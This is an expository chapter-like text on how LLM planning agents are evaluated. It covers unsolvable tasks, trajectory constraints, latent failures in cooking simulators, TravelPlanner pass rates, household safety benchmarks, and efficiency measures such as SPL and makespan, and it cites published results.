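Some tasks are impossible, and the correct output is to say so. The kitchen task would be impossible if the robot started where plan C gets stuck, with the mug in its gripper and the cupboard closed.

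Running plans can't prove that a task is impossible, because a failed plan shows only that one plan doesn't work. In a world with 16 states, a search program can check every state the robot could reach, but this quickly becomes impractical in larger worlds. A task's author can instead make it impossible on purpose and store "no solution" as the reference answer. *MUA-RL* (2025) explains that the multi-turn part of the Berkeley leaderboard has sets of tasks in which important information is missing or the available tools are insufficient. The agent should notice the gap instead of inventing a value or calling an unsuitable tool.

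In customer service, the software often allows requests that the rules forbid. In one *τ-bench* task, a customer wants to change a basic economy flight, which the airline's policy forbids. The agent has to refuse, but it can offer to cancel the booking and make a new one. Some of Shi and colleagues' banking tasks also test whether the agent turns down customers who aren't eligible for what they request.

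If a task only requires the agent to refuse a request, the correct final database is the same as the initial one. An agent that politely explains the policy will pass, but so will one that crashes or misunderstands the question, just as an empty plan gets credit for closing a cupboard that was already closed. To tell these agents apart, the grader has to check that the agent told the customer it couldn't do what they asked.

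Even then, a single average can reward the wrong behaviour. In a test with 80 solvable and 20 unsolvable tasks, an agent that refused everything would score 20%. An agent that solved 15 of the solvable tasks and never refused would score only 15%, although it is the only one that solves any tasks. Reporting the solvable and unsolvable tasks separately shows the difference. The agent that always refuses scores 0% on the solvable tasks and 100% on the unsolvable ones, while the other scores 19% and 0%.

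Some requests are possible but too vague to carry out safely, so the agent should ask a question first. *SMH-Bench* includes complaints such as the dining room feeling "like a steamer", where the right response depends on the state of the home. GPT-5 judges whether a request for clarification was appropriate. Claude Sonnet 4.6 handled 61.3% of the ambiguous requests correctly when it had to respond immediately from a summary of the home, and 91.3% when it could query the devices first.

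## Checking constraints along the way

Suppose the kitchen robot's owner wants the mug stored before the plate. Plan A follows this rule and plan B breaks it, but both run to the end and leave the kitchen in the same state, so both pass a test of the final state.

Breaking this rule doesn't block the action as a failed precondition would, because the rule is a constraint, so the checker has to look for violations separately.

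The test's author could turn the rule into a precondition by requiring the mug to be in the cupboard before the robot can put the plate there. Plan B would then fail at step 3. But this would misdescribe the kitchen, since nothing stops a real robot from storing the plate first. It would also make the test too easy for an online agent, which would get an error message for a step that would succeed in a real kitchen.

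### What the checker needs to see

Constraints differ in how much of the trajectory the checker needs.

| What the checker needs | Example | When a breach is certain |
|---|---|---|
| The final state | the stove is off at the end | after the last action |
| The order of events | the mug goes in before the plate | when the plate goes in first |
| A running total | the trip costs at most $1,700 | when spending passes $1,700 |
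| Every state | the green door stays locked | when the door is first unlocked |

An agent can turn off a stove it left on earlier, so the checker has to wait until the end of the plan to judge whether the stove was left on. The green door has to stay locked throughout the plan, so unlocking it violates the constraint even if the agent locks it again later.

If costs only accumulate, the final total is enough to check a budget, but a running total also shows which purchase put the plan over budget. *Agent Learning via Early Experience* (2025) uses a travel-planning environment that keeps a running total. In one example, after the agent picks a flight, the environment reports that the agent has spent $474 of its $1,700 budget. The final value isn't enough for a quantity that can recover, such as a battery's charge, because the battery could run flat halfway through the plan and be recharged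 before the end.

PDDL3.0, a later version of the planning language, has a notation for rules about the trajectory. Let $\varphi$ and $\psi$ be statements that are true or false in each state. The main types are:

- always $\varphi$: $\varphi$ is true in every state
- sometime $\varphi$: $\varphi$ is true in at least one state
- sometime after: whenever $\psi$ is true, $\varphi$ is true then or later
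- sometime before: whenever $\psi$ is true, $\varphi$ was true in an earlier state

The mug rule is a "sometime before" constraint, where $\psi$ is "plate in cupboard" and $\varphi$ is "mug in cupboard". Plan A satisfies it because the mug is in the cupboard from step 3 and the plate from step 5. Plan B fails because the plate is there from step 3, before the mug.

*LexiCon* (Mantenoglou, Hazra and colleagues, 2025) automatically adds such constraints to existing planning tasks. In one task, an agent in a grid of rooms has to reach a red ball, which takes four actions without constraints. The added constraints require the green door to stay locked, the agent to be in room 1 at some point, and a purple box to be in room 3 then or later. The shortest plan then takes 14 actions, largely because the agent has to go round through other doors. The constraint generator leaves out any constraint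 that the four-action plan already satisfies, since it wouldn't make the task harder.

The researchers check a plan by converting the task into an equivalent one without constraints and running an ordinary validator on it. Three LLMs failed the red ball task. OpenAI's o3 tried to pick up the box without facing it, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet tried to drop an object while facing a door, so both violated preconditions. DeepSeek R1 never took the box to room 3, which broke a constraint. Across the benchmark, LLMs, including GPT-5, did worse as the number of constraints rose.

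### Failures that don't stop the plan

In *SIMMER*, Lu, Zhang and Zhang (2026) built a kitchen simulator to find mistakes that cause no error when they happen. They took its 77 actions and 262 objects from recipes on the how-to sites wikiHow and Instructables. These allow about 46,800 plausible combinations of actions and objects, roughly twice the paper's upper estimate for VirtualHome.

In the main example, a robot slices raw chicken on a cutting board, cooks the chicken, and then prepares salad vegetables on the same unwashed board. Every action's preconditions hold, but the salad is unsafe to eat.

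The simulator finds this mistake in two phases:

1. **Step-by-step execution.** The simulator checks each action's preconditions and updates the state. It also tracks facts that have no bearing on whether an action is possible. Raw chicken makes the board contaminated, and the board then contaminates the vegetables.
2. **Audit of the final state.** The simulator looks for food that is contaminated, uncooked or unwashed, and for appliances that are still on. Contaminated vegetables count as a failure if the robot serves them without cooking them.

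The contamination fact, like the "cat petted" fact for the robot that pets a cat, lets a test of the final state detect something that happened earlier.

Lu and colleagues distinguish immediate failures, which violate a precondition, from latent failures, which are mistakes that cause no error at the time. A latent failure is irreversible if no later action can repair it. Forgetting to salt a soup is reversible because the robot can add salt later, but contaminating the salad is irreversible. Cooking the vegetables would make them safe, but they would no longer be a salad.

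The researchers gave six LLMs 100 cooking tasks, averaging 26.6 actions and 31.5 objects each. The LLMs had to write the complete plan in advance. The table shows how many of each model's 100 plans had at least one failure of each kind.

| Model | Any failure | Immediate | Latent | Irreversible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 83 | 66 | 32 | 20 |
| GPT-5.4 | 87 | 74 | 56 | 24 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 89 | 85 | 29 | 28 |
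| DeepSeek V3.2 | 99 | 96 | 48 | 36 |
| Qwen 3.5 27B | 99 | 99 | 46 | 34 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 100 | 99 | 52 | 45 |

The best model, Gemini 3 Flash, wrote only 17 plans without a failure. A grader that checked only preconditions would have passed 34 of its plans, half of which had latent failures. It would also have passed 26 of GPT-5.4's plans, and half of those had latent failures too.

Most plans with latent failures also had immediate ones, which makes the latent counts harder to interpret. In the published algorithm, the simulator records a failed precondition and then applies the action's effects anyway. This lets it audit every plan, but some latent failures may follow from actions the robot couldn't have carried out.

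### Asking the model to check itself

Lu and colleagues tested two ways to reduce failures. With self-critique, the LLM reviews its draft against a checklist and writes a corrected plan. Their own method, "counterfactual foresight", prompts the LLM to predict each action's effects, look for problems and revise the action before moving on to the next.

| Model | Faulty plans: original / self-critique / foresight | Failures per plan: original / self-critique / foresight |
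|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 83 / 73 / 76 | 2.47 / 3.01 / 1.45 |
| GPT-5.4 | 87 / 65 / 46 | 2.86 / 1.62 / 0.81 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 89 / 56 / 48 | 3.70 / 2.16 / 0.84 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 99 / 98 / 74 | 6.54 / 7.10 / 2.89 |
| Qwen 3.5 27B | 99 / 99 / 99 | 6.15 / 5.72 / 5.44 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 100 / 99 / 100 | 6.53 / 6.76 / 5.30 |

Self-critique helped GPT-5.4 and Claude a lot, but it increased the average number of failures for Gemini, DeepSeek and Llama. Foresight reduced the average for all six models, although almost every plan from Qwen and Llama still had a failure. With foresight, the number of Gemini plans with an immediate failure rose from 66 to 75, even though the average number of immediate failures per plan fell.

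The foresight prompt may not account for all of the largest gains. GPT-5.4 ran at low reasoning effort with the original prompt and at high effort with the foresight prompt, and Claude used extended thinking only with the foresight prompt. DeepSeek's settings stayed the same, and its failures still fell by more than half, so the prompt probably helps.

Both methods also give the LLM some of the rules. The original prompt doesn't mention food safety, but the checklist and the foresight prompt both warn against touching ready-to-eat food with unwashed hands. Lu and colleagues also tested the two parts of the foresight prompt separately on GPT-5.4. The instructions to track the state cut immediate failures from 1.75 to 0.69 per plan but left latent failures at about 1.1. The safety checks cut latent failures from 1.11 to 0.55 and barely affected immediate ones.

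In one of its original plans, GPT-5.4 handled raw bacon and then touched the bread with unwashed hands. With foresight, it handled the bread first. Letting GPT-5.4 see the state after every action didn't prevent such mistakes. With ReAct, a method that alternates reasoning with actions, immediate failures almost disappeared, but latent failures, such as using a contaminated board, which produces no error message, rose to 1.98 per plan.

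### Checking an itinerary without running it

A checker doesn't need a simulator if the plan already describes what happens at each point. *TravelPlanner* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) checks plans this way for 1,225 travel requests. The agent searches a database of about four million records, including flights, restaurants and hotels, then writes an itinerary for three, five or seven days. GPT-4-Turbo converts the itinerary into a structured plan, and scripts test it against two lists of constraints.

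The request doesn't mention the eight commonsense constraints:

- Everything in the itinerary exists in the database.
- No essential information is missing, such as where to stay.
- Each day's activities are in that day's city.
- The route between cities is reasonable.
- No restaurant appears twice.
- No attraction appears twice.
- The forms of transport don't conflict, as they would if the traveller both drove their own car and flew.
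- Each stay meets the accommodation's minimum number of nights.

The hard constraints come from the request. They can cover the budget, house rules (such as whether pets are allowed), room type, cuisine and transport.

Some of the commonsense constraints would be preconditions in a simulator. For example, a simulated traveller in one city couldn't eat lunch in another. Here the plans aren't run, so the scripts have to check for this explicitly. This also means that an early mistake doesn't hide later ones. A simulator that stopped at an impossible lunch on day 2 would never check the hotel on day 5.

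### Micro and macro pass rates

Xie and colleagues report two pass rates. Let $P$ be the set of plans and $C_p$ the constraints that apply to plan $p$. The micro rate is the share of all constraints that the plans meet:

$$\text{micro} = \frac{\sum_{p \in P}\sum_{c \in C_p}[p \text{ meets } c]}{\sum_{p \in P}|C_p|}$$

The macro rate is the share of plans that meet all of their constraints:

$$\text{macro} = \frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{p \in P}\;\prod_{c \in C_p}[p \text{ meets } c]$$

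They calculate both rates separately for commonsense and hard constraints. The final pass rate is the share of plans that meet every constraint of both kinds.

The two rates can be far apart, for the same reason that most plans can fail even when most of their actions work. If each plan has ten independent constraints and meets each one 95% of the time, the micro rate is 95%, but only about 60% of the plans meet all ten ($0.95^{10} \approx 0.60$).

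If breaches are not independent, a micro rate of 95% is compatible with macro rates from 50% to 95%. With ten constraints per plan, a 95% micro rate means an average of one breach for every two plans. If no plan has more than one breach, half the plans fail and the macro rate is 50%. If every failing plan breaks all ten constraints, only 5% of plans fail and the macro rate is 95%.

In published results, constraint violations range from nearly independent to almost completely clustered in the same plans. *Decoupled Travel Planning with Behavior Forest* (2026) compares many methods on TravelPlanner. One of them, RLP, met 95.3% of the commonsense constraints, and 68.9% of its plans met all eight, close to the 68.0% expected if violations were independent. Another, llm-rwplanning, scored 90% on both measures, although independent violations would leave only 43% of plans meeting all eight. It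 produces a plan only if the plan meets every commonsense constraint, so each task yields either a fully compliant plan or none.

The macro rate can be higher than the micro rate when plans have different numbers of constraints. If one plan meets its only constraint and another breaks all four of its own, the micro rate is 20% and the macro rate is 50%. This can happen with TravelPlanner's hard constraints, because easy requests have only a budget while harder ones add other requirements.

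### TravelPlanner scores since 2024

In the original tests, GPT-4-Turbo met 63.3% of the commonsense constraints on the 1,000 test tasks, but only 2.0% of its plans met all eight. Its final pass rate was 0.6%, which rose to 4.4% when Xie and colleagues supplied all the information it needed. Even then, it stayed within the budget on 25–37% of tasks, depending on difficulty, and met the minimum-stay rule on 29–37%. Both constraints depend on choices across several days. Its routes between cities were reasonable on 99% of tasks.

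More recent systems do much better:

| System | Tasks | Final pass rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-Turbo (2024) | 1,000 test tasks | 0.6% |
| STAR, a trained 7B model (2026) | 1,000 test tasks | 62.8% |
| TriFlow with GPT-4o (2025) | 180 validation tasks | 91.1% |
| Behavior Forest (2026) | 180 validation tasks | 91.7% |

In all four cases, the agent had to find the information itself. Behavior Forest reached 94.4% when it received the information at the start.

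These gains show that researchers can build or train a system to satisfy a known list of rules, not that LLMs in general have become this good at planning trips. *TriFlow* (2025) used GPT-4o, a model from 2024, so most of its improvement came from the system around the model, which divides the work among several agents and allows up to eight rounds of refinement. Behavior Forest plans transport, accommodation, meals and attractions separately, tracks a shared budget, and retries when the parts conflict. In *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Tool-Using Agents*, Wu, Sun and colleagues (2026) trained the STAR model on similar tasks, using the constraint scores as a reward. They report that leading general-purpose models such as Kimi-K2.5 still scored below 15%.

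### Safety goals in household tasks

*VestaBench* (Sadhu, Chen and Pesaranghader, 2025) applies constraints to household safety. It has 100 tasks in VirtualHome and 50 adapted from BEHAVIOR. Each ordinary task has success goals and safety goals, and the grader tests both on the final state. One task is to make toast and put it on a plate. The success goal is that the bread is on the plate, and the safety goal is that the toaster is off. The bread starts in the toaster, but one agent assumed it was on the kitchen table.

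Thirty of the VirtualHome tasks are harmful instructions, such as washing a computer mouse in the sink. The correct response is an action called "Avoid".

One of the stronger agents in the main tests used GPT-4.1-Mini to choose actions one at a time. GPT-4.1 then criticised the attempt, and the agent tried again. On the VirtualHome tasks, it had a success rate of 54% and a safety rate of 38%. The safety rate counts only plans that are both successful and safe, so a plan that fails without causing harm lowers it as much as one that succeeds unsafely.

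The agent completed 52 of the 70 ordinary tasks, 36 of them safely. It broke a safety goal in the other 16, about three in ten of the tasks it completed. It avoided only two of the 30 harmful instructions.

As in the cooking tests, it helped to tell the agent the rules. The normal prompts included safety guidelines, such as turning appliances off after use. With these prompts, GPT-4.1-Mini using ReAct completed 60% of the BEHAVIOR tasks, all safely. Without the guidelines, it completed 44%, but only 28% of all tasks safely. The effect was smaller for the agent with a critic, whose safety rate fell from 74% to 70%.

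A final-state test can't enforce all of these guidelines, though. One forbids opening a microwave while it is running. An agent could open the running microwave, take out the food, close the door and switch the microwave off, and the final state would look safe. To catch this, the grader would need to check every state for a microwave that is both on and open.

### Constraints that nobody wrote down

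Constraint checking catches only the failures that someone has written a constraint for. Lu and colleagues give forgotten baking powder as an example of a latent failure, but the audit in their published algorithm looks only for unsafe food and appliances left on, so a cake that didn't rise would pass.

A reference plan can sometimes catch errors that a list of constraints misses. If the reference plan includes washing the cutting board, exact matching rejects a plan that omits this step, even if nobody thought to write a rule about contamination. But it also rejects a plan that avoids contamination by using a second, clean board.

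Rules take less work to write when they apply to many tasks. In SIMMER, contamination depends on properties such as "protein", so the same audit covers all 100 recipes, and a new fish recipe would need only the right label on the fish. LexiCon goes further and generates its constraints automatically. This is useful for making tests harder, but choosing a door at random to keep locked doesn't reveal what people care about.

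A list of constraints can also include rules that it shouldn't. Xie and colleagues acknowledge that their commonsense constraints rest on their own consensus and that other people may disagree. *Planner-R1* (2025) shows a GPT-5 itinerary that failed because it included the same restaurant on two dates. Many travellers would go back to a restaurant they liked, so this looks like a false reject.

Test authors can look for such mistakes by checking the list itself. For *TREK*, Qi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) provide a reference itinerary for each of their 533 solvable travel tasks and confirm that it passes every check, which shows that the constraints don't contradict each other. They also removed a set of handwritten rules about which types of traveller couldn't appear in the same request. An audit had found that thousands of hotels and other services suited both types in every supposedly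 incompatible pair, and that some rules relied on stereotypes about age or disability. These checks can find rules that are wrong or impossible to satisfy, but not missing rules.

TREK also tests needs that the traveller doesn't spell out. If a request mentions children, for example, the checker looks up the facilities that families need and tests whether the bookings include them. GPT-5.6, the best of 15 models, met every constraint on 46.2% of the solvable tasks. It passed each of the other checks at least 86.7% of the time, but met the unstated needs on only 46.3% of the tasks that had them. The reference itineraries prove that an agent could meet these needs, but an agent might not be able to guess exactly which facilities are on the list.

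Scores on soft preferences also suggest that a plan can meet the explicit rules and still not suit the traveller. In *Trip+* (2026), a benchmark where the traveller's requests change during a conversation, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.90 out of 1 on hard constraints and 0.64 on soft preferences.

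## Measuring efficiency

Plans A and D both pass the goal test, but plan D wastes two actions closing and reopening the cupboard. A grader needs a measure of efficiency to record this difference.

The simplest measure compares lengths. Let $L^*$ be the number of actions in the shortest valid plan and $|\pi|$ the number in the agent's plan $\pi$. A valid plan scores

$$\frac{L^*}{|\pi|}$$

and any other plan scores 0. For the mug and the plate, $L^*$ is 6.

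| Plan | Actions | Valid | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | yes | 1 |
| B | 6 | yes | 1 |
| C | 6 | no | 0 |
| D | 8 | yes | 0.75 |
| E | 5 | no | 0 |

Without the zero for failures, E would score 6/5, the highest in the table, because it never closes the cupboard and so is shorter than any valid plan. Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues use this scoring rule for their PDDL tasks, and also give 1 to an agent that correctly recognises an unsolvable task.

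### Success weighted by path length

Researchers who test navigation agents use nearly the same formula. It comes from Anderson, Chang and colleagues (2018), in *On Evaluation of Embodied Navigation Agents*, the recommendations of a working group that wanted navigation studies to be comparable. They called it success weighted by path length (SPL):

$$\text{SPL} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} S_i\,\frac{l_i}{\max(p_i, l_i)}$$

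Here $N$ is the number of test runs. For run $i$, $S_i$ is 1 if the agent succeeded and 0 if it didn't, $l_i$ is the length of the shortest path from the start to the goal, and $p_i$ is the length of the path the agent took. Taking the larger of $p_i$ and $l_i$ keeps the score from exceeding 1. This can matter in navigation because an agent succeeds if it stops close to the goal (by default, within twice its own width), so its path may be slightly shorter than $l_i$.

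Anderson and colleagues expected 0.5 to be a good score in complex, unfamiliar buildings. They suggested having people do the same runs to find out what a good score is on each set of tests.

*ObjectNav Revisited* (Batra, Gokaslan and colleagues, 2020) lists some well-known faults of SPL. A robot that crosses 30 metres and stops just outside the success zone scores 0, the same as one that never moves. If small errors in movement decide whether a robot stops inside the zone, its score jumps between 0 and nearly 1 on almost identical runs, so testers need many runs to get a stable average. Scores from datasets with different path lengths aren't comparable, because the same detour lowers the score more on a short path. Similarly, in the kitchen example, closing and reopening the cupboard once lowers the score to 0.75 with two objects, but only to 22/24, or 0.92, with ten.

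Distance is also an imperfect stand-in for time. *Success Weighted by Completion Time* (2021) points out that the shortest path can be slow if it requires tight turns around obstacles, and that a robot can pause without lowering its SPL.

### When actions have different costs

Counting actions gives a flight and a bus ride equal weight. Planning competitions let each action have its own cost and score a plan by $C^*/C$, where $C$ is the plan's total cost and $C^*$ is the lowest possible cost. The International Planning Competition's *Evaluation schema* for 2008 defined a planner's total as the sum of these ratios over all problems, with 0 for unsolved ones. Each planner had 30 minutes per problem, and finishing early did not raise its score.

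Suppose opening the cupboard costs 3 and every other action costs 1. Plan A then costs 8 and plan D costs 12, so D's score falls from 0.75 to 0.67. When actions have different costs, the plan with the lowest total cost may not have the fewest actions, as when two train rides cost less than one flight.

### Finding the shortest length

In a small world, a program can find $L^*$ by breadth-first search. It lists every state the agent can reach with one action, then every new state it can reach with two, and so on until it finds a goal state. In the kitchen, this takes six rounds, and by then the search has visited all 15 other states. Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues used breadth-first search for all their solvable tasks, whose shortest plans have 2 to 63 actions.

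The number of states grows quickly, though. With $n$ objects, the kitchen has $2^n(n+2)$ states, which is 12,288 for ten objects and about 34 billion for thirty.

An optimal planner, such as the program Fast Downward with suitable settings, avoids visiting most of these states. It decides where to search next using a heuristic, which estimates the remaining cost from each state. If the estimate is never too high, the standard method A* search is guaranteed to return a lowest-cost plan. Good heuristics with this guarantee are hard to write. In *LeanPlan* (Pereira, Corrêa and colleagues, 2026), an LLM writes both the heuristic and a proof that it never overestimates, and the proof checker Lean verifies the proof. With GPT-5.6 Sol, this worked in all 13 domains tested.

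Optimal planners can still run out of time. Bohnet, Mozer and colleagues (2026), in *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems*, tested Gemini 3 Pro on Blocksworld, a standard planning domain in which a robot arm rearranges towers of blocks. Their optimal planner solved none of the tasks within its limit of 60 seconds. However, they had designed the main sets of tasks so that a formula gives the shortest length:

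$$L^* = \sum_{b} 2d_b + 2(g - 1)$$

The task has $g$ goal blocks, which must end up in one tower, and $d_b$ is the number of blocks on top of goal block $b$ at the start. Moving each covering block to the table takes two actions, and so does stacking each goal block except the bottom one. In one task, seven blocks cover one goal block and three cover the other, so the shortest plan has $14 + 6 + 2 = 22$ actions. The formula works only because no two goal blocks start in the same tower. (The kitchen's $2n + 2$ is a formula of the same kind.)

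If neither a search nor a formula is practical, a tester can record a person doing the task and count the actions. The count is only an upper bound on the length of the shortest plan, since people take detours too.

### When the stored best is not the best

Storing $L^*$ brings back a kind of reference answer, but the grader stores only the number "6", not a list of actions. A and B therefore both score 1. If the number is wrong, valid plans still pass but get incorrect efficiency scores.

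This can easily happen when the number comes from a planner that isn't optimal. *Can LLM-Reasoning Models Replace Classical Planning?* (Goebel and Zips, 2025) compared nine LLMs with Fast Downward, which was set to find a plan quickly and then improve it if time allowed. On 20 Blocksworld problems, Fast Downward's plans averaged 26.9 actions. OpenAI's o3-mini solved all 20 with an average of 18.5. If a benchmark had stored Fast Downward's lengths as the best, a typical 27-action plan would have scored about 1 when the correct score was at most 0.69. Capping the score at 1, as SPL does, would have hidden the mistake. Without the cap, o3-mini's plans would have scored about 1.45 based on average lengths, which would have clearly shown that the stored lengths were too high.

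A poor reference can even change which of two planners scores higher. Seipp's *Planner Metrics Should Satisfy Independence of Irrelevant Alternatives* gives an example with two problems, where $C^*$ is the lowest plan cost anyone has found so far.

| | Cost on problem 1 | Cost on problem 2 | Total score without C | Total score with C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planner A | 5 | 4 | 1.4 | 0.65 |
| Planner B | 4 | 5 | 1.3 | 0.7 |
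| Planner C | 5 | 1 | – | 1.4 |

The organisers already have a plan of cost 2 for problem 1. For problem 2, planner A's plan is the cheapest until planner C finds one of cost 1. This lowers $C^*$ from 4 to 1 and shrinks A's lead on problem 2 from 0.2 to 0.05. B then overtakes A overall, although neither has changed its plans.

The 2008 competition used the best plan found by any competitor or organiser whenever the optimum could not be found, so this could have happened there. By 2023, the organisers were trying to keep their reference costs independent of the competitors. *The 2023 International Planning Competition* (Taitler, Alford and colleagues, 2024) reports that the organisers found optimal plans for most problems and had to borrow a competitor's plan in only a few cases. For the learning track, where planners could train on each domain beforehand, the International Planning Competition's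 *Learning Track* page lists reference costs from solvers written for one domain, earlier competition planners, and eight-hour runs of the planner LAMA.

### Averaging over successes

Some studies report efficiency only for successful runs. *From Natural Language Intent to Executable Control*, for instance, averages the distance its robots travelled over those runs. This is reasonable when the success rate is reported too, but on its own it can rank agents in the wrong order.

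| | Tasks solved | Ratio on solved tasks | Average over successes | Average over all tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model X | 9 of 10 | 0.8 | 0.80 | 0.72 |
| Model Y | 6 of 10 | 1 | 1.00 | 0.60 |

Y looks better if the average leaves out the four tasks that Y failed. Those may well have been the hardest tasks and the ones on which X was least efficient.

Published results can show the same reversal. Kumar and Cohen tested ways of prompting DeepSeek V3 to find paths through a grid with two rooms. Their method, which adds corrections of earlier mistakes to the prompt, reached the goal on 89% of problems and found a shortest path on 77%. The best of the other methods, a majority vote over five answers, reached the goal on 45% and found a shortest path on 43%. Voting therefore found a shortest path in a larger share of its successes (96% against 87%), but on far fewer problems overall.

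Averaging plan lengths without checking success is even worse. In Goebel and Zips's tests, Claude Sonnet 3.5's plans averaged 16.7 actions and Fast Downward's averaged 39.6, but 58% of Claude's plans failed.

An average over all tasks also doesn't distinguish failure from inefficiency. An agent that solves half its tasks by the shortest route scores 0.5, and so does one that solves all of them in twice the necessary distance. Their success rates, 50% and 100%, distinguish them. To compare two agents' efficiency directly, a tester can use only the tasks that both solved.

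### How often valid plans are optimal

Kang (2025), in *Scaling LLM Planning*, measured validity and optimality on the same problems. His system, NL2Flow, generates tasks in which an agent has to call tools in a workable order and ask the user for any missing inputs. He tested open-weight LLMs on 2,296 easy problems and used an optimal planner to find the shortest plan lengths, which never exceeded eight steps. On the solvable problems, the best results were 86% valid plans and 69% optimal ones, so about one valid plan in five was longer than necessary. He had told the models in the prompt that shorter plans were preferable.

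These models are now old, and results vary a lot between domains. In Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues' tests, 83% of successful offline plans were of optimal length. Bohnet and colleagues' results for Gemini 3 Pro are harder to interpret. They write that its successful plans in the basic Blocksworld tasks are exactly optimal, but also that it solved about 58% of one set of tasks and only 21% optimally. The two statements are roughly compatible if most of the other plans were only slightly too long. When each tower contained two goal blocks, Gemini still solved about 58%, but only 10% optimally, and its valid plans were 25–35% longer than necessary, a length ratio of 0.74 to 0.80.

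### Actions that overlap

Length ratios ignore the order of actions, but order matters when something can happen in the background. Suppose a cook needs one minute to put a burger patty on the stove, where it cooks for five minutes unattended, three minutes to cut lettuce and one to assemble the burger. Cutting the lettuce while the patty cooks takes seven minutes in total and cutting it beforehand takes ten, although both plans contain the same actions.

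| Order | Put patty on | Cut lettuce | Patty ready | Assemble | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patty first | 0–1 | 1–4 | 6 | 6–7 | 7 minutes |
| Lettuce first | 3–4 | 0–3 | 9 | 9–10 | 10 minutes |

Both plans consist of the same three actions, so both have a length ratio of 1. Comparing their total durations instead gives 1 for the first and 7/10 for the second. A plan's total duration, from its start to the end of its last action, is called its makespan. The 2008 International Planning Competition used makespan for plans with overlapping actions.

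*Robotouille* (Gonzalez-Pumariega, Leong et al., 2025) tests this kind of planning in a cooking simulator. When an agent puts a patty on the stove, the simulator starts a timer, and the patty is cooked only when the timer reaches zero. Every action, including waiting, takes one step, so the number of steps also measures time. The benchmark has 100 synchronous problems, in which the ingredients come already cooked, and 100 asynchronous problems, in which the agent has to cook, fry or boil some ingredients.

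A run succeeds only if it reaches the goal within 1.5 times the optimal number of steps, so every successful run has a ratio of optimal to actual steps of at least 0.67. An error in the stored optimum can therefore change which runs pass. If the true optimum were 40 steps but the benchmark had stored 50, the limit would rise from 60 to 75, and runs that took 61 to 75 steps to reach the goal would pass when they should fail.

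GPT-4o, choosing one action at a time, solved 47% of the synchronous problems and 11% of the asynchronous ones. Of its synchronous successes, 55.3% were optimal, compared with 9.1% (one of 11) of its asynchronous successes. In many of the other asynchronous successes, it lost time by waiting while food cooked.

Poor scheduling explains only part of GPT-4o's drop from 47% success on synchronous tasks to 11% on asynchronous ones. Just over half of the asynchronous failures came from breaking the rule that a station can hold only one item, and the asynchronous tasks were also longer. Starting the slow jobs early seemed to help, since GPT-4o succeeded in 16% of the runs where it did so and 6% of the others. GPT-4o is a 2024 model, so its scores are weak evidence of how well current agents plan.

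### The cost of producing the plan

The resources needed to carry out a plan are separate from those the planner uses to produce it, which include tokens (the pieces of text an LLM reads and writes), calls to the model, money and waiting time. The robot performs six actions under plan A whether the LLM takes two seconds or two minutes to produce it.

Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues measured both sides for several ways of prompting offline planners. The token counts are averages over four models.

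| Method | Tokens per task | GPT-4o's success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Plan only | 1,500 | 57.5% |
| Subgoals first, then the plan | 2,900 | 75.0% |
| Written reasoning, then the plan | 4,300 | 77.5% |
| Draft, critique and revise | 7,100 | 57.5% |
| Tree of Thoughts (search over partial plans) | 32,300 | 42.5% |

Tree of Thoughts used about 22 times as many tokens as asking for the plan alone, and it did worse. Online agents cost $0.031 per task on average, compared with $0.007 offline. All the methods on the Pareto front (those that no other method beat on cost without scoring lower) were offline.

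Planning time matters when a robot or a customer is waiting. In Goebel and Zips's tests, o1 and Claude Sonnet 3.7 Thinking had the same success rate, 63.4%, but o1 took 141 seconds per plan and Claude took 113. Goebel and Zips warn that these times also depend on how busy the provider's servers are. Server load doesn't affect token counts. In Bohnet and colleagues' tests, Gemini 3 Pro used about 47 reasoning tokens per step of the optimal plan. At that rate, a 1,000-step plan would take roughly 47,000 tokens.

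Planning competitions have a separate score for speed. In 2023, a planner that took $t$ seconds, from 1 to 300, scored $1 - \log t/\log 300$. This gave a score of 1 for one second, 0.5 for about 17 seconds, and 0 for 300 seconds. *A complementary study on PlanGPT* (2026), which tests a language model built for planning, prints a different formula, $\min(1, 1 - \log(t/T))$, where $T$ is the 300-second limit. Since $\log(t/T)$ is negative for any time below the limit, this version would give a score of 1 to every plan produced within the limit.

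### When a longer plan is better

An agent can use extra actions to check its work. Suppose again that the kitchen robot's grip slips on one pick in ten. Plan A then succeeds 81% of the time. A more careful robot looks at the table after each pick and tries once more if the object is still there. Each object then has a 99% chance of being picked up, and the whole plan succeeds 98% of the time.

| | Success rate | Average score if looking counts as an action | Average score if looking is free |
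|---|---|---|---|
| Plan A | 81% | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| Plan A with checks | 98% | 0.72 | 0.95 |

If looking counts as an action, the careful robot scores lower, because even a perfect run takes eight actions instead of six. Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues avoid this penalty by leaving state queries out of the plan's length. Queries count toward a limit on calls, but the limit allows an agent to check the state before every action of a shortest plan. Not penalizing queries makes sense for their tasks, since a query would have exposed the problem in most of the failed online runs. SPL similarly ignores turning on the spot, so a robot can look all around before it moves without lowering its score. Batra and colleagues list this as a fault, and it is one if turning uses much time or battery power.

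Constraints can also make a longer plan necessary, so the grader has to include them when calculating $L^*$. In LexiCon's red ball task, constraints raise $L^*$ from 4 to 14. A grader still using the old value would score the best permitted plan at 4/14, or 0.29. Good plans also score too low when a constraint is left unwritten. For example, without a rule about contamination, a robot that washes the cutting board between the raw chicken and the salad scores lower than one that doesn't.

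## Feedback after each action

An offline agent finishes its plan before the simulator runs it, so the simulator's feedback cannot improve the plan. An online agent's score depends partly on what the simulator returns after each action, so two tests of online planning can measure quite different abilities if their simulators return different feedback.

### What the simulator returns

| Returned after each action | What the agent still has to work out |
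|---|---|
| Nothing | which actions worked, the current state, the next action |
| Success or failure | why an action failed, the current state, the next action |
| The unmet precondition | the rest of the state, the next action |
| The new state | the next action |

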